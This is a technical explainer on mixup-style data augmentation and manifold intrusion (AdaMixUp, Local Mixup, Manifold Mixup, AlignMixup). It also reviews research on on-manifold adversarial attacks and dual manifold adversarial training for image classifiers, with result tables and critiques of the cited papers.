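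Text seems more prone to intrusion. *inversedMixup* (2026) describes turning blended sentence representations back into sentences and checking their labels by hand. Intrusion was widespread at every mixing ratio, with some sentences belonging to only one of the two original classes and others to neither. The conversion itself may cause part of this, since a model that writes readable sentences may pull a blend towards real text.

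### AdaMixUp

Mixup draws its weights from the same distribution for every pair. AdaMixUp, the repair that Guo and colleagues proposed, learns a separate range of weights for each pair. It adds two networks to the classifier:

- The policy network takes two images and outputs the lower end $a$ and the width $\Delta$ of an interval between 0 and 1. The mixing weight is $\lambda = a + \Delta u$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Writing the weight this way lets gradients pass through the blend to the policy network.
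- The intrusion discriminator takes one image and estimates the probability that it lies off the data manifold. Its training treats real images as on the manifold and blends as off it. It shares all but its final layer with the classifier.

In the three-point example, a good interval for the two A points would be 0.1 to 0.3, because it would place their blends between 1.4 and 1.8, well away from the B.

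The total loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{mixed}} + L_{\text{intr}}$$

The terms $L_{\text{real}}$ and $L_{\text{mixed}}$ are the classifier's losses on real images and on blends. Up to a constant weighting, the intrusion loss for blends of two images is

$$L_{\text{intr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{off}}(\tilde{x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{on}}(x)\big].$$

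The published formula omits the minus signs, although the text describes a cross-entropy loss. Training alternates between the classifier's two losses and the intrusion loss. The discriminator lowers the intrusion loss by getting better at telling blends from real images, and the policy network lowers it by choosing mixing weights that make blends easy to recognise.

Guo and colleagues compared error rates on clean test images, using a three-layer network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and ResNet-18 for the rest:

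| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.37% | 6.92% | 6.21% |
| SVHN | 4.50% | 3.80% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the data | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the data | 28.47% | 29.39% | 26.72% |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% |

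AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight datasets, while mixup with its default $\alpha$ did worse than ordinary training on four. Some gaps are tiny; on MNIST, AdaMixUp misclassified only eight fewer of the 10,000 test images than mixup did. Blending three or four images instead of two lowered the error slightly further, and blending four brought it to 3.21% on CIFAR-10.

It is less clear that avoiding intrusion produced these gains, because AdaMixUp also trains on the unmixed images, which plain mixup rarely sees. When Guo and colleagues removed the discriminator, the CIFAR-10 error rose only from 3.52% to 3.83%, which was still better than mixup. But the CIFAR-100 error rose from 20.97% to 24.75%, close to that of ordinary training.

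On MNIST, AdaMixUp learned an interval of mixing weights that ran on average from 0.497 to 0.507, and on most other datasets the interval was also close to 0.5. This is surprising because the blend of a 1 and a 5 that looked like an 8 was also an even blend. The averages may hide differences between pairs, but they don't suggest that AdaMixUp works by avoiding even blends.

Guo and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their evidence concerns clean accuracy only.

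### Local Mixup

Local Mixup needs no extra networks. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, reasoned that blends of distant images are more likely to cross another class, and gave those blends less weight in the loss:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, L\big(f(\tilde{x}_{ij}),\, \tilde{y}_{ij}\big), \qquad W_{ij} = e^{-\beta \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}.$$

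With $\beta = 0$ this is plain mixup, and a larger $\beta$ favours close pairs. Baena and colleagues also tried hard limits, which mix only pairs within a set distance or mix each image only with its $K$ nearest neighbours. In the three-point example, a distance limit of 1.5 removes the A–A pair and returns the boundaries to 0.5 and 1.5.

Baena and colleagues analyse evenly spaced points in one dimension, where each point mixes with its $K$ nearest neighbours. $K = 0$ gives ordinary training, and mixing with every other point gives mixup. As $K$ grows, the best-fitting prediction at every point approaches the average training label, so the predictions vary less and the error on the training labels rises towards the variance of those labels. If the labels are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction lies between $16\sigma^2/K^2$ and $8\sigma^2/K$ for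 large enough $K$. Baena and colleagues call this a trade-off between bias and variance, though their "bias" is the squared error on the training set rather than the usual statistical quantity. Their derivation also gives equal weight to all pairs whose blends can reach a point, although blends of distant pairs are spread more thinly. Correcting this would probably change the rates but not the direction of the trend.

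On two noisy interlocking spirals, a toy dataset in which straight lines between points often cross the other class, Local Mixup with a short distance limit clearly beat mixup. On images, the differences in error rate were small:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | Local Mixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98 ± 0.03% | 4.13 ± 0.03% | 4.03 ± 0.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.20 ± 0.20% | 6.36 ± 0.16% | 5.97 ± 0.20% |
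| SVHN | 10.01 ± 0.15% | 8.31 ± 0.14% | 8.20 ± 0.13% |

Even these gains may be overstated, because Baena and colleagues chose $\beta$ using test-set error. On SVHN, the confidence intervals for mixup and Local Mixup overlap. On images, the hard limits did not beat mixup or even ordinary training, which suggests that distant pairs help more than they harm. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of whether two images belong together, as Baena and colleagues acknowledge.

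Mixup had a higher error than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, but their intervals overlap. The higher error has been taken as a sign of intrusion, in which a mixed sample collides with a real image that has a different label. Guo and colleagues, however, found that mixup helped on the same dataset with a different network. These collisions depend on the data and the mixing weights, so they can't fully explain a result that changes with the network.

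Baena and colleagues tested no attacks either. The "adversarial effects" in their abstract are harmful side effects of mixup.

### Relabelling the blends

A harmful blend can also stay in the training set with a better label. GenLabel, the method of Sohn and colleagues, fits a probability density $p_c$ to the examples of each class $c$ and gives a blend the label

$$\tilde{y}_c = \frac{p_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_{k} p_k(\tilde{x})}.$$

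In the three-point example, a blend that lands on the B point would get a label close to B, whichever two points were mixed to make it. Because the estimated densities can be wrong, GenLabel can also average the new label with mixup's original one.

Sohn and colleagues tested GenLabel on 109 low-dimensional datasets and reported that it improved mixup's adversarial robustness and accuracy on various datasets. This result supports a link between label conflicts and vulnerability to attack, but only for low-dimensional data, where densities are much easier to estimate than for images.

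They also found that mixup's labels can be a poor choice even without intrusion. After removing intruding blends, they replaced the straight-line change between two labels with an S-shaped one. Accuracy rose on 87 of 160 datasets, fell on 50 and stayed the same on 23.

### Accuracy over long training

Conflicting labels may do more damage the longer training lasts. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs (passes through the data), without other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, although the training loss still improved. Ordinary training showed no such decline, but the mixup model was more accurate for the first 400 epochs.

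The decline began earlier with less data. It began much later when Liu and colleagues added random crops and flips, but it still appeared in runs of up to 7,000 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Many image classifiers are trained with crops and flips, so a run of normal length may end before the decline starts.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise. They call a blend noisy if its true class is not the class with the largest share of its mixed label. Intrusion by a third class always produces such noise. A network tends to learn the patterns that most examples share before it fits the noisy labels, so early training helps and later training hurts.

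They analysed this with a simplified regression model. For a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 0, with a correct value $\theta^*$ and a shift $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ caused by the noisy labels, training follows

$$\theta(t) = (\theta^* + \theta_{\text{noise}})\big(1 - e^{-ct}\big),$$

where $c$ sets the speed of learning. If the correct value is 1 and the shift is 0.3, the weight passes through 1 on its way to 1.3, so the error falls and then rises. With a shift of −0.3, the weight would approach 0.7 and the error would never rise. The general theorem gives only an upper bound that can fall and then rise, so it makes the decline plausible without proving that it must happen.

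The explanation also assumes that every blend has a true class, even when the blend is far from any real image. Guo and colleagues leave the class of such blends undefined, so the decline on CIFAR-10 is not direct evidence of manifold intrusion.

Switching from mixup to ordinary training partway through prevented the decline. An early switch lost some of mixup's benefit, and a late one came after the network had fitted the noise.

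Liu and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, but they did measure accuracy on two newer CIFAR-10 test sets and on images with heavy random noise. With long training, accuracy fell on the newer test sets, much as it did on the original one, but kept improving on the noisy images. The best time to stop training may therefore differ for clean and robust accuracy.

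## Mixing hidden features with Manifold Mixup

Pixel blends can collide with real images because the images' positions are fixed. But training determines where a classifier's hidden features lie, so a network trained on blends of features could move the features until the blends no longer conflict. Verma, Lamb and colleagues based *Manifold Mixup* on this idea.

### The algorithm

Split the classifier $f$ at layer $k$ into the layers up to that point, $u_k$, and the remaining layers, $v_k$, so that $f(x) = v_k(u_k(x))$. Each training update then has five steps:

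1. Choose a layer $k$ at random from a list of eligible layers.
2. Run two batches of training images through $u_k$ to get their hidden features.
3. Draw a weight $\lambda$ from $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ and average the features and the labels of paired images with that weight.
4. Run the averaged features through $v_k$.
5. Compare the output with the averaged labels and update all the weights, including those before layer $k$.

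The method minimises the average of

$$\ell\Big(v_k\big(\lambda u_k(x_i) + (1-\lambda)u_k(x_j)\big),\; \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j\Big)$$

over pairs of images, mixing weights and eligible layers. If the input is the only eligible layer, this is input mixup. In their main experiments, Verma and colleagues mixed at the input or after the first or second block of a residual network, each with equal probability. A third of the updates were therefore plain input mixup. They mostly used $\alpha = 2$, which puts 69% of the weights between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% for $\alpha = 1$.

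Manifold Mixup adds almost no computation and improved clean accuracy. In an early version of the paper, the test error of a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 5.12% with ordinary training, 3.50% with input mixup and 2.89% with Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-100, a larger network's error was 22.79% with input mixup and 20.39% with Manifold Mixup.

### The flattening theorem

Suppose a hidden layer has $D$ dimensions and the data have $C$ classes. Verma and colleagues proved that if $D \ge C - 1$, and the layers before and after can compute any function, some arrangement of the features lets the network predict every mixed label exactly. (They describe this as a loss of zero. With cross-entropy, the minimum is above zero, because even a perfect prediction of a soft label has some loss.)

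The proof places all the images of each class at a single point. With three classes in a plane, the points can form a triangle. A blend of two classes then lies on the edge between their corners, and its position along the edge gives the correct mixture of labels. A blend of two images from the same class stays at their shared corner. A linear map can recover the correct label from each of these positions.

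Mixing four classes in a plane gives one point two conflicting labels. If the classes sit at the corners of a square, with A opposite C and B opposite D, the diagonals cross at the centre. That point should be labelled half A and half C, but also half B and half D. A third dimension removes the conflict by turning the square into a tetrahedron, whose edges meet only at the corners. In general, $C$ classes need $C-1$ dimensions, so ten classes need nine, far fewer than most hidden layers have.

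If the later layers are linear, all features of a class must agree in $C-1$ directions but can vary in the other $D-C+1$. With 12 hidden units and ten classes, they would have to agree in nine directions and could vary in three. Verma and colleagues call this reduction in variation "flattening".

The theorem shows that a flattened arrangement can fit every blend, but not that training must produce such an arrangement. In three or more dimensions, two line segments placed at random almost never cross, so a flexible enough network could assign a separate label to every point on every segment and leave the features unflattened. Real networks tend to compute smoother functions, which favors flattening, but the proof doesn't cover this.

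The better evidence for flattening comes from an experiment in which Verma and colleagues trained a classifier with a 12-unit middle layer on MNIST digits and mixed only at that layer. They computed singular values, which measure how far the features of one class extend along each of 12 perpendicular directions. Manifold Mixup lowered the largest value modestly, from 50.08 with ordinary training to 43.44, but greatly shrank most of the smaller values. Input mixup had no consistent effect of this kind. When they pooled all the classes, the singular values did not clearly change, so the flattening happened within classes. The flattening was weaker when they mixed earlier in the network.

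They also trained networks on two interlocking spirals, similar to the toy dataset on which Local Mixup did well. The network trained with input mixup underfitted the spirals. The network trained with mixing in a two-dimensional hidden layer fitted the training points perfectly, and it had rearranged its features to avoid manifold intrusion.

### What flattening should do to the boundary

Flattening should concentrate each class in a small region of the hidden space and leave broad regions of low confidence between classes. The decision boundary would run through those low-confidence regions, well away from the features of the training images.

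But a large distance in the hidden space can correspond to a small distance in pixels. Suppose the boundary is one unit from the features of an image. If the early layers stretch a pixel perturbation to five times its length, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 0.2 to cross the boundary. If they stretch it to fifty times its length, 0.02 could be enough. The theorem places no limit on how steep the early layers can be, so it guarantees no protection against pixel attacks. Squeezing many different images into a small region while keeping the classes apart might even require the early layers to be steeper where images of two classes look alike.

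One of the paper's measurements fits this concern. Manifold Mixup had a much lower loss than input mixup on blends of hidden features, but about the same or a slightly higher loss on blends of pixels.

The theory is more promising for changes along the data manifold. In the extreme case where $D = C-1$, every training image of a class has the same hidden features, so moving from one to another does not change the prediction. If this carried over to new images, tilting a digit or thickening its strokes would not change the prediction either.

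Verma and colleagues tested something related by rotating, shearing and rescaling CIFAR-100 test images at random. The classifiers had not seen such deformations in training. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Random change | Ordinary training | Input mixup, $\alpha=2$ | Manifold Mixup, $\alpha=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation up to 20° | 52.96 | 56.48 | 60.08 |
| Rotation up to 80° | 24.19 | 25.34 | 29.95 |
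| Shear up to 28.6° | 55.92 | 60.01 | 62.85 |
| Zoom out, 120% | 43.18 | 61.62 | 63.59 |
| Zoom out, 180% | 7.98 | 18.02 | 15.68 |

Manifold Mixup had the highest accuracy in all nine rotation and shear tests but in only four of the eight zoom tests. These gains suggest that it is somewhat more tolerant of changes that keep an image recognisable. But the changes were random, and an attacker would search for the worst one. Testing against such an attacker requires a generator. The paper on LarepMixup, a later method that mixes latent codes, reports attacks of this kind on Manifold Mixup.

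### Results under pixel attacks

Manifold Mixup kept 77.50% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10, about six percentage points more than input mixup in the same comparison. Both methods outscored adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. Part of Manifold Mixup's gain over ordinary training may not come from mixing hidden features, because the method also includes input mixup and uses soft labels throughout.

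Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement against PGD. They claimed robustness only to single-step attacks.

An appendix reports a further test in which PGD, run for 200 steps of size 0.01, cut accuracy to 1% for input mixup and 0% for Manifold Mixup. The test is in both the first version of the paper, from 2018, and the latest. The attack had no perturbation budget, so these figures are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 200 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel across its full range twice. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the image altogether, so any classifier should fail, and the gap between 1% and 0% does not show which method is more robust.

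The test was meant to detect gradient masking. If an attack fails even with no limit on perturbation size, the gradients must be misleading it. Here the attack succeeded, and Verma and colleagues took this as direct evidence that masking was not the main source of their gains. The test rules out gradients that are useless everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence against partial masking, since an unlimited attack with 200 steps can recover from many bad ones. A large gain under FGSM with no significant gain under PGD is what partial masking would produce.

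### Entangled features and curved features

The LarepMixup paper argues that the hidden features Manifold Mixup averages are entangled, meaning that each feature carries several factors at once, such as shape and colour. A mixture of them might then correspond to no realistic image, and training on it could distort the decision boundary. The paper therefore proposes mixing a generator's latent codes, which it describes as better disentangled.

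Two small examples show when the argument works. In the first, an object can face in any direction, and two features encode its direction as a point on a circle of radius 1. An object facing east has the features $(1, 0)$, and one facing north has $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 0.71 from the centre, so no direction corresponds to it. The average of east and west is the centre, which is farther from the circle than any other average. Averaging two nearly identical directions does little harm. If they differ by 10°, their average is 0.996 from the centre.

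In the second example, feature 1 is shape plus colour and feature 2 is shape minus colour, so both are entangled. Red has colour value 1. A red object with shape 0 has the features $(1, -1)$, and a red object with shape 4 has $(5, 3)$. Taking feature 1 from the first object and feature 2 from the second gives $(1, 3)$, which corresponds to shape 2 and colour −1, a colour that neither object had. Averaging the features instead gives $(3, 1)$, which corresponds to shape 2 and colour 1, so the result is still red.

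Entanglement causes problems when a method swaps individual features between images. Manifold Mixup averages features instead, which preserves any factor the two images share, as long as the features depend linearly on the factors. Averaging causes problems when that dependence is curved, as when the features lie on a circle, and this can happen even when each factor has its own features.

Direct evidence that unrealistic blends damage the boundary is hard to find. A test would compare the robust accuracy of two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with these blends. *Embedding Space Interpolation* measured distances that place most blends in empty space between the classes. Those distances are relevant to label conflicts, but they do not show whether a blend is realistic.

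To see what their blends might represent, Verma and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct images from a classifier's hidden features, then gave it blended features. The reconstructions combined recognisable parts of both images, while pixel blends looked like two overlaid photographs. They judged most of the reconstructions plausible and saw none that resembled a third class. However, this was an informal inspection, and they had trained the network only on the features of real images, so it may have made the blends look more realistic than they were.

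They also tested an ideal case in which the true factors were known, using images that a program drew at different angles. In training, one class had angles between −70° and −50° and the other between 50° and 80°. The test images had smaller angles, from −30° to −10° for the first class and from 10° to 30° for the second. Test accuracy was 1.6% with ordinary training and 0% with input mixup, far worse than guessing. When they mixed the angles and drew new images from them, accuracy rose to 94.77%. In another task, with rotated 1s and 7s, accuracy was 63.05% with ordinary training, 66.09% with input mixup and 99.06% with mixing of the true factors.

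These results support the critics' view that realistic blends are more useful than unrealistic ones, at least for clean accuracy on unfamiliar angles. But the experiment mixed known factors instead of hidden features, so it does not show how realistic Manifold Mixup's own blends are.

Mixing can produce wrong labels even when the factors are perfect. In a third task, with the same training images, the first class covered test angles from −30° to −20° and the second from −10° to 30°. Mixing the angles puts the boundary about halfway between the training groups, near 2.5°, so images of the second class between −10° and 2.5° fall on the wrong side. If the two classes are equally common, these images make up about 16% of the test set, which would leave an accuracy of about 84%, in line with the reported 84.02%.

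### Whether training makes the averages meaningful

The usual reply to the entanglement argument is that the features are not fixed. Manifold Mixup also updates the layers before the mixing point, so training can change the features until their averages fit the averaged labels. The singular-value and spiral results both support this.

In a blog post, *Manifold mixup: degeneracy?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho questions how far the training loss encourages such reshaping. He considers regression with a single number as the target and assumes that the layers after the mixing point are linear. The prediction for a blend is then the weighted average of the two original predictions, so if the errors on the original examples are $e$ and $e'$, the error on the blend is $\lambda e + (1-\lambda)e'$.

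Now let $q$ and $q'$ be the amounts by which the outputs for the two examples change when one weight in the early layers changes. With squared error, the update to that weight is proportional to

$$\lambda^2 e q + (1-\lambda)^2 e'q' + \lambda(1-\lambda)\big(e\,q' + e'q\big).$$

The first two terms also appear in ordinary regression. The last term is unusual because the error on one example changes how the network represents the other, and it is the only part that could encourage flattening. But when the network fits both original examples, $e$ and $e'$ are zero, so the whole expression is zero. The early layers then stop changing, even if the space between the features is unsuitable for interpolation. Cho concludes that training does not push the early layers to make interpolation meaningful, and he leaves open why the method works as well as it does.

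In this linear setting, his argument also weakens the flattening theorem. If a linear map predicts the exact label of every training image, the features of each class already have the same components in the directions that the map uses. Fitting the original labels is enough to produce this kind of flattening, and mixing adds no further requirement.

Ordinary classifiers don't behave this way, because they turn scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. Suppose a two-class model gives an image of class A a score of −5 and an image of class B a score of 5. Its probabilities of class B are then 0.7% and 99.3%, so it fits both images almost perfectly. If the score is linear in the features, a blend that is 70% A has a score of −2, which gives class B a probability of 11.9%, whereas the mixed label gives it 30%. The loss on the blend therefore still changes the early layers after the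 network has fitted the original images. Cho's conclusion is exact for his simplified case, but extending it to classifiers requires further argument.

His broader concern does still apply. The loss rewards a network for predicting the right mixture of labels, but it doesn't require a blend of features to represent a possible image. In the theorem's simplest solution, all cat images map to one point and all dog images map to another. The point halfway between them has a consistent label, but the features no longer contain any information about shape or colour. Training can therefore remove label conflicts and still leave blends that are meaningless as images.

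### Last-layer geometry under mixup

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined the last-layer features that trained networks produce for blended images. They used input mixup, so their results bear on Manifold Mixup only indirectly. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then plotted the features of blends from three classes at a time.

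Blends of two images from the same class clustered near a single direction for that class. The class directions approached a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which they have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With three classes, they would form three arrows at 120° to one another. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle of these channels. Without mixup, the space between the classes was much less orderly.

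The arrangement resembles the theorem's triangle, except that the features of a blend were not close to a simple average of the class features when Fisher and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They were close to that average when the loss was squared error.

The two-class example helps explain why. To give class B a probability of 30%, the score has to be about −0.85, but averaging the scores of −5 and 5 with weights of 70% and 30% gives −2. As the mixing weight moves away from 0 or 1, the required score changes quickly at first and slowly near the middle. This is also consistent with blends crowding near the middle of the channels.

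Fisher and colleagues derived the best last-layer features in a simplified model that lets every blend's features vary freely and fixes the class directions in the ideal arrangement. There, the features of same-class blends don't depend on the mixing weight, while those of different-class blends combine the two class directions in proportions that change with it. The plots for real networks matched this general pattern but not always its exact shape, and some visibly different arrangements had almost the same loss.

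They also followed how one transformer processed blends of image pairs, layer by layer. The paths suggested that input mixup produces behaviour like Manifold Mixup's in earlier layers, although the evidence comes from only a few pairs. Overall, the findings support the claim that training organises features around the blends it uses. They give less support to the idea that plain averages are the right blends, because networks trained with cross-entropy placed blended images away from those averages. The findings also describe only the last layer, while Manifold Mixup usually mixes much earlier.

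Cho recommends explicitly training the network so that small changes in the input produce small changes in the features, rather than relying on the mixing loss. One way is to require the features to predict the input. This would address the mismatch between hidden distance and pixel distance, which flattening does not resolve. However, he proposed it to make interpolation meaningful and did not test it against attacks.

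### PatchUp and AlignMixup

Two later methods change how the features are combined. Both use the grid structure of a convolutional layer's features, in which each position corresponds to one region of the image.

Faramarzi and colleagues (2020) proposed PatchUp, which mixes only selected blocks of this grid. Its hard version swaps the blocks between two images, much like CutMix but on hidden features. Its soft version averages the features inside the blocks.

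Swapping was harmful in the shape-and-colour example because it separated two features of the same object. If a block includes all the features at its positions, a swap keeps them together. Every position then holds a combination that came from one real image, which also avoids the problem of averaging around a circle. The overall arrangement is now the unrealistic part, since a dog's head may end up beside a truck's wheel. The soft version averages within its blocks, so it can still produce values that no real image would.

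AlignMixup, from Venkataramanan and colleagues (2022), deals with differences in where features appear in two images. If one dog faces left and another faces right, averaging their feature grids position by position blends the head of one with the tail of the other. AlignMixup first matches positions in the two grids by feature similarity, then averages the matched features while keeping the layout of one image. The result tends to have the pose of that image and the texture of the other.

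AlignMixup's matching makes the averaged features more likely to describe similar things, and mixing close pairs did little harm on the circle. But AlignMixup still takes straight-line averages, so it can leave the set of realistic features whenever that set is curved. Neither method checks whether its blends correspond to images that could exist.

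## Attacks that stay on the data manifold

The set of realistic photographs has no known formula, so researchers cannot directly check whether an altered photograph still belongs to it. They work around this in two ways, both used by Stutz and colleagues. One is to draw the images with a program, which makes the manifold known exactly. The other is to train a generator on real images and treat its outputs as the manifold.

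### Letters with a known manifold

The FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random, then draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. The latent code of an image consists of its class, its font and six numbers that describe the transformation. Every step of the drawing is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how a slightly larger rotation would change the classifier's loss.

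For real images, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold. They trained VAE-GANs separately on EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the classifier had to sort into male and female). A VAE-GAN combines three networks: an encoder that turns an image into a latent code, a decoder that turns the code back into an image, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones. The encoder also makes inversion fast, because the attacker can use it to compute an image's code instead of searching for one.

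Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. To attack an image of the digit 5, the attacker uses a generator trained only on 5s, so any image it generates should still be a 5. They relied on this to keep the true label unchanged, which their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires.

### How far pixel attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured how far an adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ was from the manifold by looking for the closest image on it, $\pi(\tilde{x})$, and computing $\lVert \tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$. On FONTS, they searched over the six transformation parameters and kept the font and class fixed. On EMNIST, they took the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial example and treated the flat space through them as a local patch of the manifold.

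On FONTS, the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original test image, so the distance from the manifold was about the length of the whole perturbation. This means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The cruder measurement on EMNIST gave the same result.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that training has made the loss almost constant along the manifold near $x$. Small changes to the latent code then leave the loss unchanged, so

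$$J^\top \nabla_x L \approx 0,$$

where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. The pixel gradient is then perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, and an attack that follows it must leave. The assumption cannot hold everywhere, since a latent attack would then have nothing to climb.

Simple geometry also explains much of the right angle between pixel attacks and the manifold. With a fixed font and class, a FONTS image can vary in only six of 784 independent directions. On average, a random perturbation has 0.8% of its squared length along those six, so its distance from the manifold is about 99.6% of its full length. With the 50 neighbours used on EMNIST, the distance is about 97% of the full length. The measurements show that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but not that the attacks avoid directions along it, because random noise would leave at nearly the same angle.

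### Latent attacks and test error

Latent attacks also fooled the classifiers, although Stutz and colleagues found successful ones much harder to obtain. On FONTS, the altered images were shifted or tilted letters. On EMNIST, the attack changed stroke thickness or removed the tail of an 8, and on Fashion-MNIST it removed the collar of a pullover. Most of the altered CelebA faces looked unrealistic because the VAE-GANs modelled faces poorly.

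Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks for each training set size, to find out what makes a classifier resist these attacks. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together. The link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed with test error, except in networks with adversarial training.

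They concluded that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image that the classifier gets wrong, just like an ordinary test error. A theoretical result by Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) is consistent with the other half of the finding. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, they proved that for two-layer ReLU networks with ordinary training, a larger gap between the intrinsic and ambient dimensions makes them more vulnerable to off-manifold attacks but does not affect their accuracy on new data.

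Test error still differs from on-manifold robustness because it is an average over naturally occurring images, while an attacker searches for the worst image near each one. A classifier could misclassify only 1% of plausible images, and an attacker could still reach one of those from most test images.

If latent attacks find ordinary errors, training on them should improve clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this with on-manifold adversarial training, which applies the usual min-max scheme to the latent code. It lowered the test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned manifold matched the data less well. The benefit returned on both datasets when they replaced the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, so the generator's quality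 had limited the earlier result.

### Photographs rebuilt with StyleGAN

Digits, letters and small pictures of clothes contain little texture. Lin and colleagues wanted to test natural photographs, but a manifold learned from them would have differed from the true one by an unknown amount. They avoided this problem by changing the data to fit the generator.

They selected 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet categories, then trained a single StyleGAN on the training images. StyleGAN is a generator that first converts a random vector into a "style code" and then draws an image from it. For each photograph $x$, they searched for the style code $w$ that minimised

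$$\text{LPIPS}(G(w), x) + \lVert G(w) - x\rVert_1.$$

LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, and the other term compares their pixels. Lin and colleagues then used the rebuilt image $G(w)$ in place of the photograph. In the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, every image lies exactly on the generator's manifold and has a known code. The conference version of the paper used an extended set of style codes because they considered photographs easier to embed there.

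On these images, Lin and colleagues found that adversarial training on pixels gave little protection against latent attacks, and that adversarial training on latent codes gave almost none against pixel attacks.

In a similar experiment on smaller images, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used generators that take the class as an input, which should help preserve the true label. The robust accuracies were:

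| Dataset | Training | PGD | OM-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on pixels | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on latent codes | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on pixels | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on latent codes | 3.21% | 26.66% |

On MNIST, adversarial training on pixels almost solved the problem of pixel attacks and gained less than five percentage points against latent ones.

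Lin and colleagues' results also show that clean accuracy is an unreliable guide to on-manifold robustness. They trained one classifier on one-step latent attacks and another on five-step latent attacks. The one-step classifier had higher clean accuracy (80.77% vs. 78.10%) but lower accuracy under OM-PGD (20.19% vs. 27.53%). Both had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary classifier (74.72%), which agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold training can help generalization.

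### Dual Manifold Adversarial Training

Since each kind of training protected against a different attack, Lin and colleagues combined them. Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT) generates a pixel attack and a latent attack for every training image and adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big) + \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i+\zeta)),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

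The attacks remain separate, so the classifier never trains on an image with both kinds of change. It needs the generator only during training.

Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers against attacks absent from training, such as artificial fog, snow and JPEG compression. These are still adversarial attacks, in which the attacker chooses the distortion to fool the classifier. The table gives accuracy on the rebuilt test images:

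| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial, pixels | Adversarial, latent codes | DMAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.72% | 73.31% | 78.10% | 77.96% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 38.88% | 0.25% | 37.86% |
| OM-PGD | 0.26% | 7.23% | 27.53% | 20.53% |
| Fog | 0.03% | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 0.06% | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic warping | 1.20% | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| JPEG | 0.00% | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
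| $L_2$ pixel attack | 1.70% | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |

DMAT kept almost all the pixel robustness of ordinary adversarial training and about three quarters of the latent robustness of on-manifold training. It also had the highest accuracy against every unseen attack. Fog was the only unseen attack in the table where latent training alone beat pixel training alone. A generator can vary a scene's lighting and contrast, and training on those changes may also help against fog. The $L_2$ result is harder to explain, because latent training alone gave little protection but adding it to pixel training raised accuracy by more than nine points.

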